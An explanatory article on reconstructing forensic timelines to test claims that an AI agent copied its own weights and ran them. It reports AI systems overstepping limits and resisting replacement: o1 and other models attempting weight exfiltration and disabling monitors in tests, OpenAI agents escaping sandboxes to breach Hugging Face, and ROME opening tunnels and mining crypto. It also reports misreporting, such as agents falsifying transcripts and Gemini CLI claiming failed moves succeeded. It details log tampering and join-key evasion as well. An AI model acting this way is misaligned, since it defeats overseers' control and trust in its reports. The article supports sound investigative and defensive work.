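# Reconstructing a timeline from several sources when an AI is alleged to have copied itself

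## What must a timeline show before we can say that an AI copied itself and the copy ran?

In AI safety, self-replication means that an AI system sets up another working instance of itself without a person carrying out the steps. Researchers worry about it mainly because switching off one machine does not stop an instance on another. So far, the evidence that it can happen comes from experiments. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's report on one such experiment from 2026, knew of nobody who had done it with a locally run language model outside a test. Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimate in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes.

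When someone alleges that an AI copied itself, investigators need to find out whether files moved and whether anything used them afterwards. One record is rarely enough, so they assemble a timeline, a dated sequence of events, from the records of several machines and services. Each machine or service kept its records for its own purposes and by its own clock.

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are stored on disk as files, often very large ones, and do nothing until a program loads them into memory and gives the model some text. The model then produces only more text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness sends the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and starts again. A model and a harness together make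 an agent. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes this arrangement in the same experiment, in which the research group Palisade connected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba to a harness, instead of using the public chatbots, so that the models could run commands and interact with other computers.

A transcript is the record of an agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results, usually written by the harness. A log is a file in which other software, such as an operating system, records events as they happen, normally with a time. It matters which program wrote a record because a transcript holds what the model wrote and what the harness returned to it, while a log on the receiving computer comes from software that did not help produce the agent's account of its own work.

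In a hypothetical case, an agent runs on a computer, host A, using an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The model has 27 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, which fill 54 GB at two bytes each. The agent can log in to a second computer, host B, which has a GPU, the kind of processor that runs large models. The operator finds a transcript without timestamps that contains a command to copy the weight files to host B and ends with the message that replication is done. A colleague concludes that the AI has copied itself and that the copy is running.

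### Five claims

The colleague's conclusion bundles together five claims:

1. The agent tried to copy the weight files from host A to host B.
2. A complete copy of those files existed on host B.
3. A program on host B loaded the copy, which means that it read the weights into working memory or GPU memory, ready for use.
4. The loaded copy ran, which means that it produced output.
5. The copy acted as an agent, with a harness that carried out its commands and returned the results to it.

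Attempting a copy, completing it, loading the model, running it and having it act are separate stages, and each can happen without the next. A copy command can fail because the disk on host B fills up, the login expires, or the connection drops after 40 of the 54 GB. To establish that all the files arrived, somebody has to look at host B itself or at a record that host B made. A complete set can then lie on the disk for years, since people often back up weights without running them, and an investigator cannot tell from the files alone whether a program ever opened them as a model. A program that does load them may crash before anyone sends it a question. A model that answers one test question has run, but if no harness passes its answer on, it has not acted on anything.

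Proving the last claim, that an agent is active on host B, does not prove the others. The harness on host B may send all its requests to the model on host A, so host B could show plenty of agent activity without having the weights. A model that does run on host B may also have come from somewhere other than host A. Zhou and Freeman point out that a self-spreading agent could carry its weights along or download them again from a public hub, and a download would leave the same files, byte for byte, on host B. Distinguishing a copy from a download therefore requires records of where the files came from, together with evidence that the model was loaded after the copy.

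Researchers who test for self-replication have made the same separation. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one task, in its category for obtaining weights, in which an agent must get a set of weights out to another server. It has a different task, in its category for replicating onto compute, in which an agent must create and deploy copies of itself. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University used a strict definition of success in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They counted a trial as successful only if the new system had the same functionality as the old one, stayed alive afterwards and was separate from it. They expected to find two processes on a machine where such a system was alive: a server program that holds the language model and answers queries, and an agent program that takes on tasks and calls that server.

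In three of ten trials with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the system lacked the knowledge to replicate itself. In some failures, it did not account for the need to start a model process. It either started the agent program, got no response and tried again, or set up a dummy server and treated that as the replica's model. An investigator who arrived afterwards would have found an agent program in the first case and a listening server in the second, and might have mistaken either for a working copy, although neither had a model running behind it.

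Partial success like this is likely to be common in real cases. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters and under can already complete many of the steps of replication but make mistakes when they have to carry them out in sequence. The invented model on host A falls in that range. If it did try to copy itself, perhaps the most plausible result is that only some of the five claims would be true.

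### Why "done" proves so little

The transcript from host A ends with a statement that replication is done. The transcript is decent evidence for the attempt, since it contains the copy command. But the closing statement is almost no evidence for the other four claims, because a model can produce that text whatever the state of host B.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of a trial, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked a flight, but whether it has done so depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, an agent's message that it copied itself doesn't establish that the copied weight files exist or that a process has loaded them.

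An agent can also falsely report that a task is "done" without any intent to deceive. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* concerns a July 2025 report by Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who had asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to reorganise a folder. According to a news account that the database reproduces, the agent's command to create a new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed and "moved" the files there one after another. On Windows, moving a file to a destination that does not exist renames the file instead, so the moves overwrote all but one of them. Anyone who read only the agent's progress reports would have thought that the files were safe in the new folder.

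Some parts of a transcript deserve more trust than the closing message. If the agent asked host B for a list of files and the harness returned one with the right names and sizes, that is real evidence that the copy was complete. An investigator will still want a second record from outside the harness, because agents can falsify transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts by running a different command from the one displayed.

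### The Apollo tests of December 2024

The public treated these claims as one in a well-known case that began in December 2024, when Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. The paper examined whether models would secretly pursue a goal when the material they were shown gave them a reason to. OpenAI reported some of the results when it released its model o1.

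Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* reports that testers gave o1 a goal and told it to pursue that goal at all costs. In the test relevant to copying, o1 then found memos, ostensibly from its developers, that described it as misaligned and said a new model would replace it. *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways*, DeepLearning.AI's summary, adds that the material gave the file locations of o1 and its successor, which was on a separate server. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to exfiltrate its weights (move them elsewhere) and overwrite the new model.

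The much-quoted 5% figure comes from a different test, in which o1 tried to disable a monitoring mechanism, not copy itself. Without the instruction to pursue its goal at all costs, o1 never tried to exfiltrate anything, although Google's Gemini 1.5 did. Transformer left that instruction out of its first version and added it in a correction. Apollo presented the exercise as a test of whether a model was capable of working out that it had to preserve itself to reach its goal. The rates are therefore not estimates of how often o1 would behave like this in ordinary use.

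The "weights" file was almost certainly a stand-in with a suggestive name, while the actual o1 went on running on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI itself puts the word in quotation marks. Pan and colleagues note that o1 was accessible only as a remote service, which is why they could not use it for their own experiment, so an outside tester's environment is very unlikely to have contained the real weights. This is an inference from how OpenAI distributed the model, but a fairly safe one. If so, even a perfect copy of the file would have contained no model to load.

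So the o1 result supports only the claim that the model attempted to copy itself. Tests of some other models got slightly further along the list. The DeepLearning.AI summary gives separate rates for attempts and completed copies, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest of both, at 15% and 10%. Even for Claude 3 Opus, which was also a hosted model, "copied itself" can only mean that a file reached the place where the model sent it.

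Press reports were less careful to distinguish an attempt from a success. DesignRush's *OpenAI's o1 Lies to Developers to Save Itself From Being Shut Down* said that o1 "was caught" copying itself onto a new server. BGR wrote that the AI tried to save itself "by copying its data to a new server", which leaves unclear whether the copying succeeded. The full headline of Soap Central's *Conspiracy theories pop up as OpenAI's o1 model reportedly goes rogue* said that o1 replicated itself during a shutdown test, but the article reported an attempt in about 2% of test cases. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's o1 model tried to copy itself during shutdown tests* used "attempted", but gave the destination as "external servers", which makes a test environment sound like the open internet. Someone who read only the headlines could easily have believed that a copy of o1 had escaped.

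### What was allegedly copied?

The confusion over o1 would have been smaller if people had first asked which files were supposed to have moved. Investigators have to settle this before they look for evidence, because "itself" can refer to different things, and each leaves different traces.

Many agents send requests over the internet to a model hosted on its developer's servers, and they normally have no access to its weights. Such an agent can still copy its harness, along with the instructions and notes that shape its behavior. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives an example using OpenClaw, an open-source harness. An owner tells her agent to make a copy of itself. The agent uses her credentials to rent a virtual server, downloads OpenClaw's public code onto it, copies over its own personality files and starts the new instance. The two agents have the same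 character and quasi-goals, though no weights have moved. The essay treats copying the files and getting the new instance to run as separate steps, so a timeline needs separate evidence for each when a harness is copied, too.

The essay puts the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another at about 50 KB, against roughly 1 TB for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. The invented model's weights are 54 GB, about a million times as much as those files. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, the 50 KB would take a twenty-fifth of a second and the 54 GB twelve hours. O'Reilly, in Futurism, thinks somebody would notice if 100 GB went through a company's network for every newly hacked machine. Nobody would notice 50 KB, so if an investigator searches the network records for a huge transfer and finds none, that is some evidence that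 weights weren't copied, but it doesn't show whether a harness was.

The type of copy also affects how it can be stopped. As Pan and colleagues observe, a replica of an agent built on a hosted model still depends on a server that nobody has replicated, so if the developer shuts that server down, the original and the replica both stop. The replica might switch to another provider first, but it would then depend on that provider. Shutting down the developer's server would not stop a copy of the weights that runs on its own hardware.

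Palisade's 2026 tests include an intermediate case. The hosted models could not access their own weights, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that they instead copied and launched the weights of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. A Claude model thus left behind an agent that ran on Qwen, not a second Claude. This can be called self-replication, since one agent produced another, but the timeline has to name the copied files, because an entry that reads only "model copied to host B" would hide the substitution.

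In the invented case, the allegation is that the model's weights were copied, which is possible because the model's files are on host A, where the agent can read them. The timeline would confirm this if it showed that all 54 GB were copied from host A to host B, and that a program on host B then loaded that copy and produced output from it. If host B holds only the harness, configured to call the model on host A, the agent did spread in a sense, but the colleague was wrong about what was copied.

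## Which records cover each stage, and how are they matched to one another?

In the invented case, the only record so far is the transcript from host A. Besides transcripts, investigators can usually get each host's logs, network flow records and, if somebody rented a machine or storage, the cloud provider's audit trail. GPU telemetry (periodic measurements of a graphics processor) provides most of the evidence about loading.

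### Transcripts

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what a personal AI assistant leaves behind on the computer it runs on. They installed OpenClaw, an open-source harness, on a virtual Linux machine and gave it a series of tasks. They saved an image of the disk after each task and compared successive images to find which files had changed.

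OpenClaw keeps almost everything in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The most detailed files there are the transcripts, which get two entries whenever the agent uses a tool. The entry for the call contains the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The entry for the result contains the same identifier, the output, an error flag and a timestamp. For shell commands, it may also include the duration in milliseconds and the exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed.

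The harness can write a result only after the tool returns it, so the result's timestamp should fall at or just after the end of the command. Subtracting the command's duration gives an approximate start time. This works badly for a copy that the agent starts in the background, because the command returns at once. An exit code of 0 after 40 milliseconds would show that a 54 GB copy had begun, but not how it ended. The invented transcript has no timestamps, so on its own it gives only the order of the agent's actions.

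The harness often saves the transcript where the agent can reach it. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces* lists the transcript folders for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. All three are in the user's home directory, so an agent that runs shell commands as that user can normally edit the files. OpenClaw's separate runtime log provides a partial check. It records the start and end of each tool call with the same call identifier as the transcript, so a call that is in the log but missing from the transcript suggests tampering. OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours, so an investigator has to collect them quickly.

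Gruber and Hilgert also found that when OpenClaw hands part of a task to a subagent, the instructions appear in the subagent's transcript under the role "user", although another agent wrote them. To learn whether a person ordered the copy, an investigator has to trace such an entry back to the parent agent's transcript. The same request can also leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. An agent told to copy a model could likewise use any of several tools, so if a trace seen in a test run is missing, that is weak evidence that no copy took place.

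Gruber and Hilgert examined only files on disk, not memory or network traffic, and only on one operating system. Other harnesses may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert cite an earlier study of Microsoft's AutoGen that recovered no structured record of tool calls.

### Host logs

Most Linux machines record logins by default, but they record process starts and file access only after an administrator has switched on auditing. An audit entry for a process start contains the program's path, its arguments, the user, the process ID (the number the operating system gives a running program), the ID of the parent process that started it, and the start time to the millisecond. Unless auditing also covers exits, a copying program that ran for eight minutes has only one entry, which shows when it started.

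On host A, such an entry would show that the copy command in the transcript actually ran. On host B, an entry for a model server with the copied files' path among its arguments would show that somebody tried to load them, though the server might have crashed before reading anything.

The modification time shown in a folder listing can be older than the copy, because common copying tools can carry over the original file's time. A weight file on host B may therefore appear to date from the day somebody first downloaded the model to host A. Linux also records when a file's entry on the disk last changed. Ordinary tools cannot set that time at will, so it is a better guide to when the file arrived, but renaming the file or changing its permissions resets it.

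The copying tool also affects whether a file's name shows that the file was copied in full. By default, rsync writes each file under a temporary name and renames it when it is complete, whereas scp uses the final name from the start. If the agent used scp, the file sizes also have to match, because a full list of the right names on host B does not show that the copy finished.

A login entry contains the user name, the connection's source address and port and, for logins with a cryptographic key, the key's fingerprint. Its timestamp shows when host B accepted the login. The traditional log format records this time to the second and omits the year, while newer formats record it to the microsecond.

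Anyone with administrator rights on a host can change all of these records. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate break-ins, includes a machine on which the attacker cleared the authentication log and another on which the attacker forged a program's timestamp to mislead anyone building a timeline. If the agent's login on host B had administrator rights, the only host B logs that are independent of the agent are those that host B had already forwarded to another machine.

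### Flow records

A flow record summarises a network connection but leaves out its content. It gives the two addresses, the two ports (numbers that distinguish a machine's connections from one another), the protocol, the number of bytes and packets, and the times of the first and last packet.

Routers and cloud networks issue flow records at intervals, so a long transfer is usually spread over several of them. Amazon's cloud groups traffic into windows of up to ten minutes, records times to the second and delivers each record some minutes after its window closes. An investigator measures a transfer by adding up the bytes from all its windows, and dates it by the packet times rather than the delivery times. Some routers count only a sample of packets, perhaps one in a thousand, and scale up the result, so their byte counts are estimates.

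*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for a security team, reproduces an alert that shows how much network evidence can leave unanswered. The alert gives an internal address with source port 34770, an external address with port 443, and a first-seen time of 14:01:15 UTC on 6 July 2026. The domain belonged to Cloudflare's tunnel service, which makes internal machines reachable from outside, so the external address was presumably Cloudflare's, and the alert does not identify the machine at the other end of the tunnel. The analysts wrote that they could not confirm the cause of the activity. Someone would have to check the internal machine to find which process was using port 34770 at that time.

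Flow records can also help check the last of the five claims, that the copy acted as an agent. If the harness on host B sends its requests to the model on host A, the two machines exchange traffic steadily. A harness that calls a model on its own machine normally uses an internal connection that never reaches the network. Agent activity on host B without traffic to host A therefore suggests a local model, unless host B called another company's model.

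### Cloud audit trails

A cloud audit trail records each request to the provider's management functions, such as starting a machine or creating a user. Each entry contains the function, its parameters, the ID of the credential that authorised the request, the address the request came from and the outcome. Amazon's CloudTrail records the time the request completed, to the second, and the entry typically arrives about five minutes later. *Adaptive Security Policy Management in Cloud Environments Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated attacks in a test account, and CloudTrail captured events including an attacker's creation of a new user and the misuse of an access key.

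The provider writes the cloud account's audit trail, so an agent that controls only a host cannot alter it. The account's administrators decide how much the trail covers. It usually records reads and writes of individual stored files only if somebody has switched that logging on. Without it, an agent could pass the weights through cloud storage and leave no entry for the transfer. The trail also doesn't cover what happens inside a rented machine. It can show that somebody rented host B with a GPU at 14:00, but that is consistent with many ordinary uses as well as with an attempt to replicate.

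| Record | One entry contains | Its time marks | Usual resolution | Who controls it | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Tool, arguments, output, sometimes duration and exit code | End of the tool call, if the harness writes times at all | Varies by harness | Operator of the harness; often the agent too | Attempt; complete copy, if it includes a file listing from host B |
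| Process start | Program, arguments, user, process ID, parent | Start | Milliseconds | Host's administrator | Attempt; attempted load; agent activity |
| File event | Path, operation, process ID | The single operation | Milliseconds or finer | Host's administrator | Complete copy; opening of the files before a load |
| Login | User, source address and port, key fingerprint | Acceptance of the login | Seconds to microseconds | Host's administrator | Attempt |
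| Flow record | Addresses, ports, bytes, packets | First and last packet in a window; delivery is later | Often seconds | Network operator or cloud provider | Attempt; complete copy, mainly by ruling it out; agent activity |
| Cloud audit trail | Function, credential ID, source address, outcome | Completion of the request; delivery is later | Often seconds | Cloud provider; account administrators set its coverage | Attempt; complete copy through cloud storage; agent activity |

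None of these records shows directly that the model produced output. If the model server on host B logged the requests it answered, that log could show this.

### Join keys

A join key is a value that appears in two records and ties them to the same event. In the invented case, an investigator can start from the transcript and work toward the files on host B.

The copy command in the transcript specifies the SSH key file that the agent used to log in (SSH is the standard protocol for remote logins on Linux). The investigator computes the key's fingerprint on host A to use as a credential ID, then searches host B's login entries for it. A match establishes that someone used the key on host B, but if other people or agents hold the same key, it does not establish who.

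The matching login entry also gives host A's address and a source port, say 51514. A flow record with the same two addresses, source port 51514 and the SSH port on host B belongs to the same connection if the times overlap. The times matter because Linux reuses source ports, by default from a range of about 28,000. Many networks also replace the address, and often the port, at their edge, in which case the investigator also needs the address translation log.

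The flow record can be matched to the model by its byte count. The invented model is 54 GB, or 432 billion bits, so a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second needs at least 432 seconds, or 7.2 minutes, to transfer it. In practice the transfer takes closer to 7.7 minutes, because every packet also carries addresses and other overhead. For the same reason, the flow record should show more than 54 GB. With ordinary packets of 1,500 bytes, of which about 52 are headers, the total is around 56 GB.

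A much smaller flow cannot be a full uncompressed copy. If the flow record shows 3 GB, or if a connection at 1 gigabit per second lasted only 90 seconds and so could carry at most 11 GB, then that connection did not deliver the whole model. But there are several ways to end up with a working model on host B anyway:

- The agent may have split the transfer over several connections or days, so the investigator has to add up all the traffic that could have reached host B, including traffic through other machines.
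- Some of the files may have been on host B already, in which case rsync would skip them.
- The agent may have converted the weights to four bits per parameter before sending them. They then fill only 13.5 GB and can still run, usually with some loss of quality. Ordinary lossless compression saves far less, perhaps a third.

A large network flow is weaker evidence that the whole model was copied than a small flow is that it wasn't. Two failed attempts of 30 GB each add up to more than the size of the whole model, and 56 GB of encrypted traffic could equally be a backup.

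The next key is the process ID, which links the connection to the files. Host B's audit log records the ID of each process that wrote a file. Linux reuses these IDs and restarts the count at each boot, so process 4412 on Monday and process 4412 on Tuesday may be unrelated. The boot ID, a random identifier that Linux generates each time it starts, distinguishes processes from different boots, and the process's start time distinguishes processes that used the same ID within one boot. If one process, matched by all three values, descends from the agent's login and wrote all the weight files, the files came in through that login.

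Model servers often run in a container, an isolated environment with its own process numbers, so the same program may be process 1 inside the container and process 5120 in the host's log. The two can be matched by the container ID, a long string that the container software assigns, because it appears in both the host's information about the process and the container software's own records. This match helps the investigator determine whether the program that opened the files on host B was the same one that later served a model.

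The last record is the file hash, a short string computed from a file's entire contents. For practical purposes, no two different files share a hash. If every weight file on host B has the same hash as its counterpart on host A, host B held a complete and intact copy when the hashes were computed. A hash doesn't show when or how a file arrived, so investigators need the login, the connection and the process ID to tell whether the files were copied from host A or downloaded from elsewhere.

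### How Hugging Face reconstructed an intrusion by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the following month, the agents worked in sandboxes, closed-off environments without direct internet access. From 8 July they got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, might have material relevant to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems from a publicly reachable application they had taken over at the cloud company Modal. Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that independently investigated the agents' behavior, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board,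 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents took datasets, credentials and source code while looking for answers to their test, and did not replicate themselves.

When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, on 16 July, it had only what SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the victim's view. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion and that the company did not know which model the agent ran on.

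Hugging Face's fuller report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, followed on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary at length, including its explanation of how the company built its timeline. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's logs from the launchpad. The agent had encrypted many of its payloads and split them into chunks, and Hugging Face deciphered most of them with the help of open-weight language models. It then mapped the logged actions to shell commands and to submissions to the application on the launchpad, and correlated them with its own logs from its dataset-processing machines, its API (the interface through which programs send it requests) and the affected containers.

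Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions this way, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day, with 7,677 of the actions on 11 July alone. Hugging Face also used language models for the sorting, and said in its first disclosure that this took hours instead of days and helped to separate genuine impact from decoy activity. The platform's own logs are important for making that separation, because a matching entry there shows that an attempt recorded in the agent's log had an effect on the platform.

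Flow records could not have linked the launchpad to the compromised machines because there was no direct network path between them. Commands and results instead went through Hugging Face's API and through datasets that the agent used as dead drops. OpenAI's report describes one such channel, in which a script on each compromised machine fetched a file of commands from a dataset every five seconds, ran any new ones and uploaded the results to the same dataset in files specific to that machine. Investigators could therefore use the names of the dataset and the result files as join keys. The upload time of a command would precede its execution by up to about five seconds, and the results would be uploaded later still.

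The two companies' accounts also differ in a way that an analyst merging them could mistake for a contradiction. OpenAI's table of events puts the first execution of the agents' code on the launchpad at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, six hours after the first action Hugging Face recovered. Both are probably right, because the launchpad's logs included submissions to the application, which an agent could make before it had found a way to run commands there. An analyst who labelled every entry in those logs "code execution" would date the takeover six hours too early.

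Several of the agents' methods would defeat the join keys of the invented case:

- An agent downloaded a private archive of 16 MB, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. None of the parts would have the archive's hash, although their sizes should still add up to roughly 16 MB.
- Agents downloaded a private file of 731 MB to the launchpad, and a few hours later downloaded it again to OpenAI's environment, with Artifactory as a relay. The connection that brought it into the sandbox would have had Artifactory's address at the other end, so the size is a better link to the source than the addresses are.
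- In one place the agent replaced a program's name lookup with a fixed network address, as the code reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, shows. Such a connection leaves no entry in a log of name lookups.
- Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so its ID alone could not identify the agent that had used it.

Container IDs would also have had limits. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes a passage from the report in which each short-lived environment started from scratch, and the agent rebuilt its tools and carried on. A container ID would link events within one environment, but an investigator would need something else, such as a shared dataset or token, to follow the agent from one environment to the next.

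A file identifier can sometimes connect records even if no file moves. On 26 May, weeks before the intrusion and in an unrelated workload, OpenAI's agents requested the same file from two Hugging Face datasets by its content identifier, which in the system they used is the file's hash. About an hour later, agents sent a Google search for that identifier through a relay they had set up in the meantime. The identifier connects these requests, though they took different routes to different companies.

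OpenAI and Hugging Face also used shared values to work out who was behind the intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in somebody else's account at a third company. According to OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, as recounted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI wrote more cautiously in its report that this match made a common incident possible. That caution seems right, because unrelated intruders can obtain the same stolen or leaked credential. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same third-party account. An unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to match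 on the credentials, the server name and the account.

### How Alibaba traced firewall alerts to a model in training

Sometimes the records share no such value, and investigators have to match them by time. *Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, a model that a team at Alibaba trained to carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Early one morning while ROME was being developed, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The violations included traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal network resources.

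The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured firewall or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and traces from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and executed code. The model's logs for those episodes contained the tool calls that had led to the traffic.

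The agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. This kind of connection is started from inside and lets an outside machine in. The agent had also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It did both without being prompted to. The paper describes no copying of the model, so this was not self-replication either.

The paper doesn't give the tolerance within which two timestamps counted as a match, and the coincidence in time would be weak evidence on its own. If agents were executing code during 95% of the training time, ten alerts at random moments would all coincide with code execution about 60% of the time, whatever their cause. If the figure was 5%, ten chance coincidences would be practically impossible. The contents of the logs make the case convincing, because a tool call that opens a tunnel explains an alert about a tunnel far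 better than a nearby timestamp does. When many agents run on the same servers at once, timestamps may still leave several candidates for an alert. Tracing a source port in the firewall's record through the host's logs to a process and its container would narrow them down to one.

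## What traces does loading a copied model leave?

Suppose investigators in the invented case have used matching hashes to establish that host B holds all 54 GB. They still don't know whether a program loaded the files or produced any output from them. Loading takes several steps, and most of them leave a trace, but other activity can usually leave the same trace.

People normally run open-weight models with an inference server, a program that loads the weights and answers requests. Three common ones are vLLM, which people mostly use on data-centre GPUs; llama.cpp, which also works on ordinary processors; and Ollama, which makes models easy to install on a personal computer.

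### From program start to first answer

The first trace is the process start. For vLLM and llama.cpp, the arguments usually include the model's path. Ollama's main server runs in the background and starts a second process, a runner, when it receives a request for a model. The runner's arguments include the path of the weight file, which Ollama names after the file's SHA-256 hash. If the agent imported the file into Ollama unchanged, an investigator can compare that name with the hash of the file on host A.

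The program then opens the weight files. If an administrator has set Linux to audit that folder, the audit log gets an entry with the path, the process ID and the time. The log omits the reads that follow because there would be too many of them, so a program that read only the first kilobyte of a file leaves the same entry as one that read all of it.

vLLM and llama.cpp usually memory-map the files. This means that they ask Linux to treat a file as part of the program's memory and to fetch each piece when the program first needs it. Linux lists the files that each running process has mapped. While llama.cpp runs a model on an ordinary processor, the weight files normally stay on that list, which is about the best link between a process and a file that an investigator can hope for. But the list disappears when the process ends, and a server that has moved the weights to a GPU may already have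 dropped the files from it.

Reading 54 GB takes 18 seconds at 3 GB/s, a reasonable speed for a fast solid-state drive. Linux keeps a running total of the bytes it has read from each disk, and the monitoring tool sar, if enabled, typically saves the figures every ten minutes. An 18-second read between two records still shows up in the second one, because it adds 54 GB to the total, or an average of 90 MB/s over the ten minutes.

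A flat total doesn't rule out a load, because Linux keeps recently written files in spare memory. If host B has 128 GB of memory and the load follows soon after the copy, the server may get the weights from memory and read little from the disk. A flat total is much better evidence if host B restarted between the copy and the supposed load, since a restart empties the memory.

On a machine with a GPU, the server loads the weights into GPU memory as it reads them, then reserves more memory for the text it will process. vLLM and llama.cpp also run a short warm-up computation before they are ready, so the GPU is briefly busy even if nobody sends the model a question.

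All three servers print messages as they start. vLLM's messages include its progress through the weight files, how long the load took and how much GPU memory the weights occupy. llama.cpp prints the file's path, size and numerical precision. These messages are more specific than any hardware measurement, but vLLM and llama.cpp send them to the screen by default, so they survive only if the output was saved. If the server ran in a container, the container software normally keeps the output until somebody deletes the container.

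The server also opens a port, by default 8000 for vLLM, 8080 for llama.cpp and 11434 for Ollama. An open port doesn't prove that a model was loaded. Ollama listens even when it has no model loaded, and llama.cpp's server starts listening before the model finishes loading, returning an error to health checks until then.

The last trace is the request log. A successful request for a chat answer is good evidence that the model ran. In Ollama, however, a request with an empty prompt loads the model and returns a success code without producing any text. While vLLM is busy, it prints about every ten seconds how many tokens (words or parts of words) it is generating per second, and a figure above zero means that it produced output. Inference servers don't usually log the text of their answers by default, so these records rarely show what the model wrote.

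### What GPU telemetry can and cannot show

NVIDIA's command-line tool nvidia-smi shows the ID and GPU memory use of each process, and the power and utilisation of the whole card. It shows only the current state, so there is a history only if somebody saved one. Many clusters collect the history with a different NVIDIA program, DCGM Exporter, which by default takes readings every 30 seconds and gives the memory for each card, not each process. NVIDIA's driver also has an accounting mode that records the process ID, running time and peak memory of programs that have ended. An administrator has to switch this on beforehand, and the records disappear when the driver reloads.

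With readings every 30 seconds, the 18-second load can begin and end between two of them, so that one shows a nearly empty card and the next shows 54 GB in use. The investigator then can't see the rise itself but can place it within that 30-second window. Later readings also show the memory in use, because it stays occupied for as long as the server keeps the model loaded. vLLM and llama.cpp normally keep it loaded until somebody stops them. Ollama by default unloads a model after five minutes without a request, which still leaves time for about ten readings.

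The amount of GPU memory in use is a poor guide to which model was loaded. By default, vLLM reserves around nine-tenths of the card's memory, so on an 80 GB card it occupies roughly 72 GB whether the weights fill 54 GB or 5 GB. Memory use may pass through 54 GB during loading, but a reading may miss this. llama.cpp reserves an amount closer to what the model needs. NVIDIA's tools report memory in mebibytes (1,048,576 bytes each), so 54 GB of weights would appear as about 51,500 MiB. An investigator who read this as 51.5 GB might wrongly conclude that part of the model was missing.

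Utilisation and power readings help distinguish a model that is loaded but idle from one that is generating text. An idle model occupies memory while utilisation stays at zero. NVIDIA defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of the last sample period in which the card was executing any program. That period lasts a second at most, so readings taken every 30 seconds miss most GPU activity. At 30 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes ten seconds, so it may fall between two readings and not appear in either.

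Data-centre cards also keep a running total of the energy they have used, which can reveal work done between utilisation readings. Suppose the card on host B draws 60 watts when idle and 300 watts when generating text. Over 30 idle seconds it uses 1,800 joules. If it spends ten of the 30 seconds generating an answer, it uses 4,200 joules. The higher total shows that the card did some work, but the warm-up after loading a model would also raise it.

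GPU telemetry shows how much memory is in use and how busy the GPU is, but not which file was loaded. The 54 GB could belong to the copied model, another model of the same size, a training job or a physics simulation. To connect the memory to the copy, an investigator has to find the process that held the memory and show that it, or a closely related process such as its parent, opened the copied files. Related processes matter because vLLM and Ollama both divide the work between processes, so the one that somebody started may hold no GPU memory while its child holds all of it.

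### Innocent reads and unreliable access times

Many programs read weight files from beginning to end without running a model. A hash check or a backup of the 54 GB reads as much from disk as loading the model does, and a malware scanner may read the files too. The audit log records each of these programs opening the same files for reading that an inference server would.

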